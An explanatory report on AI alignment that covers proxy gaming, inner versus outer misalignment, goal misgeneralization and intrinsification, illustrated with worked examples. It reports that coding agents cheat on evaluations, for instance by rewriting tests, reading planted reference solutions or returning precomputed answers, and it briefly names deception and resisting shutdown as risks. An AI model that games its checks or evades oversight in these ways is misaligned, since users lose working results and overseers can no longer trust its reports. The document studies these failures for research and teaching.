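# Proxy Gaming, Goal Drift and Intrinsification Without an Inner-Outer Split

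## The rogue-AI list and the distinction it does not draw

In writing about catastrophic AI risks, a "rogue AI" is a system that pursues goals against human interests and that people can no longer steer or stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gave one of the plainer accounts of how such a system might come about. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, all then at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, usually write for machine-learning researchers, but they wrote this paper for a general audience, with stories and a deliberately simplified style.

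The overview sorts catastrophic risks into four sources. The first is malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI for purposes such as engineering pandemics or mass surveillance. The second is the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. The third is organizational risk, meaning accidents at the places that build and run AI. The fourth is rogue AI. The overview also cites an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and gives each source a type of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the race, accidental for organizations and "internal" for rogue AI. "Internal" seems to mean only that the problem lies in the AI system itself rather than in a criminal who misuses it or the company or market around it. The overview describes the mechanisms in the rogue AI part as more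 technical and more speculative than the rest.

The rogue-AI list has four headings. Proxy gaming happens when people give a system a measurable proxy for their goal, and the system does well on the proxy but fails at the goal. Goal drift happens when the goals of a system, or of a group of systems, change over time. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown, usually because these help with almost any goal. Deception happens when a system creates false beliefs in its overseers, for example by behaving well only while someone is watching.

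Hendrycks and colleagues discuss intrinsification under two of their four headings, goal drift and power-seeking, and do not give it a heading of its own. Intrinsification is the process by which something first sought as a means comes to be sought for its own sake, as when a person who wanted money for what it buys ends up wanting money itself. They describe it as one mechanism that could make goals drift, and return to it under power-seeking, where power changes from a means to an end. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, keeps the same four headings and discusses intrinsification in the same two places. The Center for AI Safety's short public summary lists five items, but the extra one is resisting shutdown.

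The list does not distinguish errors by where they arise. In one case from the overview, a program trained on points in a boat-racing game circled three targets forever and never finished the race, because points were the wrong thing to reward. In another, a fictional story about deception, a company trains a system until it passes every safety test, but the system still has a goal of self-preservation, which nobody rewarded and the training failed to remove. The first fault lies in the score, and the second in what the system learned while being scored. The overview describes both without noting this difference, though there may have been good reasons for that, given its intended readers and the remedies being considered.

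### Three goals and the gaps between them

Understanding why those faults differ requires a rough idea of how training works. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers choose a way of scoring outputs, run the network on examples, and use an algorithm to make many small adjustments to the weights, each in whatever direction improves the score.

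The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training a chatbot. The model first gains general knowledge through pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. In post-training, developers may show it further examples of the work they want, or may use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Sometimes the rewards come from people's judgements of the answers. For tasks like mathematics and code, where answers can be objectively right or wrong, developers can reward correctness instead.

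The algorithm works from the score alone. It has no access to what the developers had in mind when they chose that score. Nor does it write a goal into the network: it keeps whichever weights did well on the training examples, and nothing in the procedure settles what those weights will do on other examples. So there are three things that may come apart:

- the intended goal, which is what the developers or users actually want from the system;
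- the specified objective, meaning the reward, loss, labels or feedback with which the developers train it ("loss" is just a score where lower is better);
- the learned goal, which is what the trained system in fact pursues.

A specification error is a gap between the intended goal and the specified objective, and a learned-goal error is a gap between the specified objective and the learned goal. Researchers more often call these outer and inner misalignment, and sorting failures into one or the other is called the inner-outer split.

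In this report, saying that a system "pursues" a "goal" means that it reliably and competently brings about some kind of outcome in more than one setting. This does not imply that it has wishes or feelings. "The specified objective" is a simplification for any system with several rounds of training, since text prediction, human ratings and automatic checks are different scores and may conflict. The instructions that a user types into a finished system are separate from this objective, because they direct what the system does but did not shape its weights.

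The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". For misspecification it cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Its category is a little wider than specification error as defined above, since it also counts an imperfect goal supplied by a user. The report and the 2023 overview both use the example of an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". The overview opens its rogue-AI chapter with this example, as evidence that AI is hard to control. The report calls the chatbot misaligned in the sense that nobody intended such outputs. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether the training signal favoured threats or the model picked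 up the habit in spite of it, and the transcript alone cannot settle the question.

### Where the split comes from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named and defined the two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, starting from a narrower worry than the one above. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward.

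If training finds a network that works by planning, that network is an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they gloss as "below", in contrast to "meta") and call its criterion the mesa-objective. The programmers choose the base objective, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

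If one assumes that the network plans perfectly for its own objective, the arrangement fits in a line:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, the way it acts with those weights. Training selects the weights whose policy does best by $O_{\text{base}}$, while the network selects its policy using $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The two objectives are linked only through the policy, so training cannot act on $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly, and any mesa-objective that leads to high-scoring behaviour on the training examples is sufficient.

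In their toy case, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and the reward does not favour learning either goal over the other. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the door, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, the problem is that the training mazes never separated the two goals, not that the reward was wrong.

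A network that doesn't plan is like a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle because a person optimized it for that job, but it runs no search and has no objective inside it. Hubinger and colleagues thought many networks of their day were like this, bundles of finely tuned rules of thumb. On their 2019 definitions, such a network has no mesa-objective, so it cannot be inner-misaligned however badly it behaves. But they qualify this restriction in a footnote, saying that their real worry is optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

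Later writers have mostly dropped the restriction. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats mesa-optimization as one type of a more general failure that can occur without explicit search. It uses three objectives much like the three goals above, and describes outer misalignment as a discrepancy between the "ideal" and "design" objectives and inner misalignment as one between the "design" and "revealed" objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes policies that do no planning, because it counts as a goal any internal representation, explicit or not, that functions as one. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats inner alignment as the general question of whether any model with a perfect reward function pursues the intended objective or a proxy that correlated with it in training.

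But usage hasn't settled. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) gives both a general definition of inner alignment and the formal one from 2019. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as separate mechanisms, either of which may lead a model away from a correct objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) still explains inner alignment in terms of mesa-optimizers, while *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026) defines the whole alignment problem as a mismatch between what people really want and the proxy that training rewards, which covers only specification error.

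Everything below uses the wider sense, in which a learned-goal error is a gap between the specified objective and what the system in fact pursues, whether or not it runs an internal search. The drawback is that if behaviour is the only evidence, anything can be said to have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a brick perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like that brick. The usual answer is to require coherent behaviour, so that a robot has a learned goal worth discussing if it competently does the wrong thing in a new room, but has merely failed if it bumps into the walls. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes a condition of this kind. The condition leaves borderline cases, but they matter less here than the clear ones.

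The overview and this literature also use the words "internal" and "proxy" differently. Inner alignment is so named because that gap lies wholly within the machine-learning system, but the overview also lists proxy gaming, a fault in what people give the system, under an "internal" cause. In the overview, a proxy is something people give the system, while in *AI Deception* and in the 2019 paper's discussion of "proxy alignment", it is something the system has learned in place of what people gave it. So "the AI pursued a proxy" can describe either error.

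### One robot, either fault

Suppose a company wants its cleaning robot to clean floors and leave the rest of the home alone, but trains it with rewards for collecting dust. A buyer comes home to find that the robot has sucked the soil out of every flowerpot.

Perhaps the company weighed the bag after each run and gave the robot one point per gram. A gram of soil would then earn as many points as a gram of dust, and a pot holds far more soil than a floor holds dust. In that case, the robot's learned goal matches the specified objective, but that objective is wrong.

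Or perhaps the engineers were more careful, and measured dust collected as the fall in dust on the floor between the start and end of a run. Emptying a flowerpot then earns nothing. But the test apartments had no plants in them, so every gram in the bag had come off the floor, and "get dust off the floor" and "get dust into the bag" led to the same actions and the same points. The robot learned the second. (One could object that this score is imperfect too, since it includes no penalty for wrecking plants. True, but the robot gained no points by wrecking them, so the omission doesn't explain why it went for the pots.)

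In a third possible case, the company rewards the robot for the weight of what is in its bag, as in the first version, but the robot has only ever found dust on floors, so it learns to clean floors and leaves the flowerpots alone. The buyer would never hear about the two errors because they happen to cancel, so good behaviour does not prove that either gap has closed.

| Specified objective | Learned goal | Flowerpots | Error |
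|---|---|---|---|
| Grams in the bag | Grams in the bag | Emptied | Specification error |
| Fall in dust on the floor | Grams in the bag | Emptied | Learned-goal error |
| Grams in the bag | Clean floors | Untouched | Both, cancelling out |

Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot very similar to this one, which goes after the soil in a potted plant because it maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. They present it as a case of learned-goal error, which it is only because the training reward was for cleaning. If the reward had been for the weight of the dust, the same behavior would be a textbook case of proxy gaming.

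Someone with only the four headings would probably label the buyer's complaint "proxy gaming" in either version, since a full bag stands in for a clean floor in both. The label would fairly describe what the robot did, but the engineers wouldn't know from it whether to look at the scoring rule or at the apartments, a distinction the list doesn't name.

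## Proxy gaming as an error in the given objective

Of the two robots that emptied the flowerpots, only the one that earned a point per gram was gaming a proxy under a literal reading of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that finds a loophole and so achieves the proxy but fails at the real goal. Hendrycks's textbook describes it more mildly as optimizing a proxy in a way that turns out badly by the standard of the "idealized goal". Both versions require the system to succeed on the proxy. The robot scored on the fall in floor dust earned nothing for the soil, so it did not meet this requirement.

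Let $U(b)$ be how well a behaviour $b$ serves the intended goal, and $S(b)$ its score on the specified objective. Proxy gaming is behaviour with a high $S$ and a low $U$. If $S$ and $U$ were the same, no such behaviour could exist, so a system can game its training objective only if that objective contains a specification error. Such an error may never lead to gaming. Gaming also doesn't show what goal the system learned, because a system can earn a high $S$ without pursuing $S$.

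Both works explain gaming with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The fuller version is that a pattern that has held so far will tend to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. The more commonly quoted version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Hendrycks finds too crude because some measures hold up under pressure much better than others. The textbook calls the total effort that goes into raising a proxy "optimization pressure". It depends on the incentives, the optimizer's ability, and how long the optimizer has had. A measure can therefore work well for the first half of a training run and fail in the second.

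### The boat race in numbers

The boat that OpenAI trained in 2016 never finished its race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. OpenAI reported that it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, finishing earns no points, and a game lasts three minutes, just long enough to complete the course. A boat that races well hits 30 targets on the way, earning 100 points per minute. A boat that stays in the lagoon can hit three targets every 15 seconds as they reappear, earning 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 points per minute.

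| Behaviour | Points per minute | Share of the course covered |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting near the start | 20 | 5% |
| Racing clumsily | 60 | 60% |
| Racing well | 100 | 100% |
| Circling in the lagoon | 120 | 10% |

Over most of the score's range, more points mean better racing. Hendrycks notes the same of the real boat, which learned to steer because steering earned points. A developer who stopped training at 100 points per minute would have had a good racing boat and no reason to distrust the score. The correlation breaks in the last 20 points. If the targets took 20 seconds to come back, circling would earn only 90 points per minute, so racing would earn more and the same flawed score would look fine.

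A bonus for finishing fixes this only if it is large enough for the length of the game. Over three minutes, circling earns 360 points and racing earns 300, so any bonus above 60 is enough. But if a game lasts ten minutes, and a boat that has finished stops scoring, circling earns 1,200 and the bonus has to exceed 900. If a developer tuned the bonus on short games, the boat would go back to circling the lagoon in long ones.

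DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, classed the points as a shaping reward, meaning extra pay along the way that makes a hard task easier to learn. In this case the extra pay changed which policy was optimal. DeepMind notes that shaping rewards can do this unless they are "potential-based". Leaving aside any discounting of later rewards, a potential-based reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

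$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ might be the distance the boat has covered along the course. The boat gains a point for each metre forward and loses one for each metre back. Around any closed loop the gains and losses cancel, so circling earns exactly zero.

### Points, or these three targets

Circling was the best policy under the reward, but we can't tell from the score whether the agent had learned to pursue points. Similarly, we couldn't tell from mazes with only red doors whether an agent had learned to reach doors or red things. If the three targets always sat in the same lagoon, an agent that had learned to score points and one that had learned to circle in that lagoon would both earn 120 points per minute.

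Moving the targets would distinguish an agent that had learned to score points from one that had learned to circle in the old lagoon. Suppose the developers put the targets in a different bay, with the same value and timing, and ran the agent without further training. The first agent would find them and get back to about 120, while the second would keep circling skilfully in the old lagoon without scoring. If the boat just ran aground, that would not be evidence of either goal.

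The specification error exists whatever the result. An agent that stayed in the old lagoon would also have a learned-goal error, which nobody had noticed because it did not lower the agent's score. Correcting the scoring and retraining would get the boat round this course, but might still leave it with a goal like "follow this shoreline" instead of "finish the race".

### Why proxies go wrong

The textbook's intuitive explanation for proxy gaming is that "the designer has chosen the wrong proxy", but it argues that practical constraints often leave no perfect proxy to choose. It describes three defects.

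Structural errors come from measures that leave out things people care about. In one simulation that Hendrycks describes, a system was supposed to cut the average commute where cars join a motorway, but its proxy was the cars' mean speed, and it kept the joining cars off the motorway. Again with invented numbers, nine cars at 30 metres per second and one stuck on the ramp have a mean speed of 27. If the tenth car joins and all ten slow to 25, the mean falls even though no car is stuck any longer. Structural errors also arise when organizations break a goal into parts. A company that wants long-term profit sets a target for quarterly sales, the sales department turns that into a target for the number of phone calls, and the staff make short, useless calls.

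A second defect is that evaluators have limited time, sensors and computing power, and they make mistakes. For example, people watching through a single camera approved of a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. The last defect is lack of adaptivity, in which a once-adequate proxy stays fixed while circumstances change or others learn to beat it. Hendrycks compares this to a bank that has to keep updating its defences because robbers change their methods. Updating a proxy also carries a risk, since standards may just creep upwards, as some people say has happened with school tests.

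Structural errors and limits to supervision are specification errors almost by definition, because the fault is in the score or the feedback before the system learns from it. Lack of adaptivity also fits as long as training continues and the score moves further from what people want, but it fits less well once training ends. The 2023 overview lists a similar cause, except that the AIs, rather than the proxies, may fail to adapt to new circumstances. A system that learned from a good score and then behaves badly somewhere new has a learned-goal error, or has simply failed.

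### A wrong target that nobody gamed

One of the overview's main examples involves a bad proxy but no loophole. US healthcare software identified patients who might need extra care, partly from their recent healthcare costs. A 2019 study found that it assigned the same risk level to white patients and considerably sicker Black patients, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. According to the overview, the software identified fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have.

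Consider two equally sick patients whose care costs $10,000 and $6,000 a year. A program that predicted costs perfectly would rank the first as needing more help, and a better program would make this error more reliably. This is purely a specification error, and the remedy is to predict something other than cost. Unlike in the lagoon example, the program didn't find an odd behaviour that earned a high score, and no correlation broke down under pressure, since cost and need already diverged in the records. The case counts as proxy gaming under the textbook's broad wording, but hardly under the wording about loopholes.

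In the YouTube case, the gaming can be attributed to the recommender or to the people who made the videos. The overview describes recommendation systems that try to maximize the time people spend on a platform and end up selecting enraging and addictive content, which is a specification error like the boat's. The textbook describes the video makers, some of whom used misleading titles and thumbnails, or increasingly extreme material, to raise their watch time. They were not systems in training, and they knew what viewers and YouTube would have preferred. Even a recommender that had learned to predict watch time perfectly would have kept promoting their videos, so engineers would have found no fault in the model. YouTube eventually changed the objective by giving watch time less weight and adding other measures.

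### When the proxy is itself a trained model

People can't rate every answer a chatbot produces in training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the chatbot to score well with that network. Hendrycks counts reward models among proxies and warns that a reward model may be a poor stand-in for human values if it is too small or had too little training.

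Suppose human raters carefully reward accuracy, and nearly all the accurate answers they see include references. The reward model may learn to score answers by whether they include references. This is a learned-goal error, in the loose sense in which a predictor has a goal, because the reward model was trained to match the ratings and learned something else. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the chatbot against it, and the chatbot learns to fill its answers with made-up references. The reward model's learned error has become a specification error for the chatbot, because the chatbot's specified objective is the reward model's score, and made-up references raise that score.

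The question "inner or outer?" has no single answer for the whole arrangement, but the developers can still find where the mistake came in by showing the chatbot's answers to the raters. If the raters like the answers that the reward model scored highly, the ratings were at fault. If the raters object to those answers, the fault is in the reward model.

An arithmetical example in the textbook shows why a trained network can be easy to exploit. A simple classifier adds up ten numbers, each with a weight of plus or minus 1. For one input the total is −3, which it converts to a 5 percent probability that the input belongs to a certain class. An attacker who can change each number by only 0.5 can raise the total by 5, to 2, which raises the probability to 88 percent. In a version with a single number, a change of the same size only moves the probability from 88 to 82 percent. Small errors add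 up when something exploits many of them at once. An algorithm that adjusts a chatbot to score well on a reward model is in much the same position as the textbook's deliberate attacker, and a long answer gives it far more than ten numbers to change.

### Gaming a test that never trained the model

After training, a language model can also encounter proxies that were not used to train it. For example, a user might ask it to fix a bug and make the tests pass, and the model might rewrite the tests. These tests are part of an instruction rather than a specified objective, because they were not used in training. The case still resembles ordinary proxy gaming because the tests were a stand-in for a working program.

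METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explains in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it calls cheating on its tests "reward hacking" by convention, though the models get no reward for their scores. It treats the cheating as evidence of what the models learned earlier.

Models could have learned to rewrite the tests in at least two ways. The training tasks may have had loopholes, so that cheating sometimes earned rewards. That would be a specification error in training, and the model then continued to cheat when working for users. Or the graders may have been sound, but the model learned "get the checker to accept this" when the developers wanted "write a program that works". Those two goals earn the same rewards if the checker can't be fooled. The second case would be a learned-goal error, though the transcript of the model rewriting the tests could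 look exactly the same.

### How often coding agents do it

The measurements below all come from finished models, so the proxy in each case was a deployment metric. They don't show how often a model gamed a reward during its own training.

METR found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, one of its sets of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or around 30 percent. METR suggests that cheating may be more common on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also be harder. In one case, o3 had to write fast code, and instead wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed. When METR asked o3 whether its plan in that case fitted the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The boat could not have been asked a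 similar question, because it had no concept of a race. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

Warnings had a larger effect in a later experiment. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests into each of 89 computing tasks, and automatically logged every time an agent opened those files. They ran five agents with no warning, with a general warning against unintended ways of solving the task, and with more specific warnings, the most explicit of which was not to read the folder.

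| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates the cheating. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read them and offered to start again without them. The general warning is the fairer test, and it roughly halved the cheating rate for every model but Gemini.

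These percentages depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of the same models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same four cheated at most 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated most of the four in the planted-folder tasks and least on ImpossibleBench. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, outside the model's training environments. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outline of the model's system card, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 percent. With an instruction against cheating, the rates fell to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6.

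Measured rates of cheating are far lower when nobody plants an opportunity to cheat and only successful cheating counts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed logs from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that agents had reached the solution by cheating in at least 0.1 percent of logs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and at least 0.3 percent from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

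A model may also try to cheat when there is nothing to gain. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks in a sealed environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly all the models searched for leaked answers anyway. These searches couldn't raise any score, so they weren't successful proxy gaming, but they are good evidence of a learned habit. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that did leak answers, which would mean it originated in a specification error. That is plausible, but the study didn't examine the models' training.

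The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but 20 sealed tasks are weak evidence for that, and results from Cursor, which sells a coding tool, suggest otherwise. In Cursor's tests, the same model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark fell from 91.2 to 82.0 percent under stricter conditions. Cursor blames reward hacking for gaps of this kind, though some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate help.

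*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the best evidence that training matters. The study used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to record sales and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. The study compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. On average it rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. Part of the rise may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The paper offers two explanations for the rest. The models may have gamed similar tasks in training, or they may have generalized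 to gaming from training runs in which they did nothing wrong. The first would be a specification error and the second a learned-goal error, and comparing finished models cannot distinguish between them.

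## Intrinsification, or learning a means as an end

Gui's coding models looked for leaked answers in a sealed environment. If leaked answers had helped them earn rewards in training, they were still pursuing a means that was no longer useful. Intrinsification is one possible explanation for such behaviour.

The 2023 overview suggests how a person might come to want money for itself. Getting what one wants feels good, and having money usually goes together with that feeling. The brain therefore associates the two, until receiving money is pleasant even if the person buys nothing. Similarly, an AI trained by reinforcement might start to seek out a condition that often coincides with achieving its goal.

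Hendrycks gives two everyday examples in the textbook. A teenager listens to a band to fit in with a group and comes to love the music. A seven-year-old joins the Cub Scouts for the activities and grows attached to the pack. In an AI system, a goal acquired this way could take precedence over the one the developers specified. Such a goal would also be hard to predict, because it depends on the details of the system's environment and history.

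The overview discusses intrinsification under goal drift, but Hendrycks puts it under "emergent goals" in the textbook's chapter on single systems, right after a passage on mesa-optimizers. The first heading suggests a goal that changes over time, and the second suggests a goal that training got wrong.

### Money, virtue and the sea

Hendrycks cites a draft on moral philosophy, Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), for the word "intrinsification". In it, Bostrom tries to explain how people come to care about morality. People learn to predict what will make others angry with them, and they have selfish reasons to avoid it. Bostrom suggests that "a sufficiently reliable proxy for later instrumental reward" may eventually become valued for its own sake. In the moral case, particular human emotions and biases help this happen, and psychopaths may lack them. A neural network may lack them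 too, which weakens the human examples as evidence about AI.

The idea of intrinsification is much older than the word. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill defended the claim that people desire only happiness, so he had to explain why some people desire virtue for itself. He compared virtue to money, which is worth only what it will buy, though many people come to want to have it more than to spend it. Mill thought the same of power and fame, which attract people at first because they help so much in getting other things. He argued that when one of these becomes an end, it becomes part of the person's happiness rather than a means to it.

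Intrinsification isn't bad in itself. Mill was glad that people come to value virtue as an end, but he warned that the love of money, power or fame can make a person harmful to others. Bostrom thinks that morality may require people to internalize some of its motives, and that someone who behaves well only from fear of punishment would be morally defective. If a model learned honesty because honesty was rewarded, and stayed honest where a flawed reward favoured lying, its developers might be pleased. The model's learned goal would differ from its specified objective and be better.

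The psychologist Gordon Allport made a stronger claim in 1937, under the name "functional autonomy". He argued that an adult motive no longer draws its strength from the motive it grew out of. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living and later becomes a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea. This is a stricter test than Mill's because the man must still want the sea long after he has stopped earning his living from it.

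### How a key comes to be worth 0.9

Temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, shows how a means could acquire value of its own. The system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward it can expect from each situation $s$. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it just got plus the discounted value of the situation it has reached:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

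Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than the system estimated.

Suppose a system picks up a key, carries it to a chest and opens the chest. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Picking up the key gives no reward. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, and start both estimates at zero.

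| After run | Value of holding the key | Value of standing at the chest with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Many | 0.9 | 1 |

The value starts at the chest and spreads back to the key. Suppose the system then finds a key in a place it had valued at zero. Picking it up produces a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. Many training methods use errors like this to determine which actions to make more likely, so training can strengthen the habit of picking up keys even though no key has ever earned a point.

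The calculation does not require the key to cause the reward. If a bell always rang one step before the system reached the chest, the sound would gain value too. Bostrom requires only that a thing reliably predicts reward, so his wording fits this case better than Mill's, which refers to means.

If someone takes the chests away, so that a key leads only to the end of the game, the key's value falls only if the system is still learning. The next run halves it from 0.9 to 0.45, and the one after that halves it again to 0.225. If the chests are left in place but emptied, the key keeps its value of 0.9 for one more run of learning, because the chest's value has to fall first. If the developers have frozen the weights, the key's value stays at 0.9 however many useless keys the system picks up. By Allport's standard, only the frozen system has anything like an autonomous motive, and only because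 it can no longer learn.

The learned estimate changed, but the reward function gave nothing for a key and 1 for opening a full chest throughout. Hendrycks describes a stimulus that eventually triggers the brain's reward signals on its own. In most artificial systems, however, the reward comes from code or a judge outside the network, and association cannot make that code reward keys. The prediction error of 0.81 is a better counterpart to the brain's signal. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in 1997 that some dopamine neurons signal this kind of error, so part of what people call the brain's reward signal may be closer to the error than to the reward.

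### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tests a version of this game, which Matthew Barnett had suggested two years earlier as a simple way to produce a system with the wrong learned goal. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

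The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. For example, a training maze might have 5 keys and 10 chests, so the agent can open at most 5 chests and every key is worth fetching. A test maze might have 10 keys and 5 chests, so the agent can still open at most 5 chests, but half the keys are useless.

The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

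They also plot the agent's average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. This gap is weaker evidence than the detours, because any agent earns less in mazes that offer less reward. It would be more useful to compare the agent's reward with the most it could have earned in each test maze. Confusion about the new mazes doesn't easily explain the detours, because a confused agent would wander aimlessly, whereas this one was good at finding keys.

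Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys turn up more often than rewards do, which makes a goal of getting keys easier to learn. The 2019 paper on learned optimization gives a related reason. A network that pursues a useful means directly doesn't have to work out each time how the means leads to the end, so it can use its computing power to make better plans. Evolution selected only for reproduction, for example, but a child who avoids pain for its own sake doesn't have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having children twenty years later.

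*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar result with shields. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In longer games the monsters eventually disappeared, but the agent kept collecting shields. It shifted somewhat towards apples, though less than an agent trained on games of 200 steps. Whether a system treats something as a means or an end can evidently be a matter of degree.

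In both experiments, a system pursues a means beyond its usefulness, but neither experiment shows the means becoming an end. The agent in the maze may have first learned to fetch keys to open chests and later come to pursue them regardless. Or it may have learned early on that keys are good and never represented their purpose. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to save copies of the agent during training and run each one in mazes with surplus keys. If early copies left the surplus alone and later ones collected it, the test would show intrinsification in the full sense.

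### Side-effect and instrumental alignment

The 2019 paper uses "proxy alignment" for a network whose own objective differs from the training objective but rises along with it in training. It describes two special cases, which differ in whether pursuing the network's objective raises the training objective or the reverse.

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the learned objective also raises the training objective. The paper's example is a robot that tries to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. In instrumental alignment, the network raises the training objective as a means to its learned objective. The robot that emptied the flowerpots is an example if its training rewarded cleaning, because it cleaned floors to get dust into the bag.

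The surplus keys are a case of side-effect alignment, because getting keys made it possible to open chests. The word "instrumental" is confusing here, because Langosco and colleagues list the experiment under "instrumental goals", meaning that keys are instrumental to the reward. In the 2019 paper's "instrumental alignment", the instrument is success at the training task.

| What the system pursues | What training rewards | Causal link in training | Type |
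|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Opening chests | Keys make it possible to open chests | Side-effect |
| Sweeping | Clean floors | Sweeping cleans floors | Side-effect |
| Dust in the bag | Clean floors | Cleaning floors fills the bag | Instrumental |
| The sound of a bell | Opening a chest | One lever rings the bell and opens the chest | General case |

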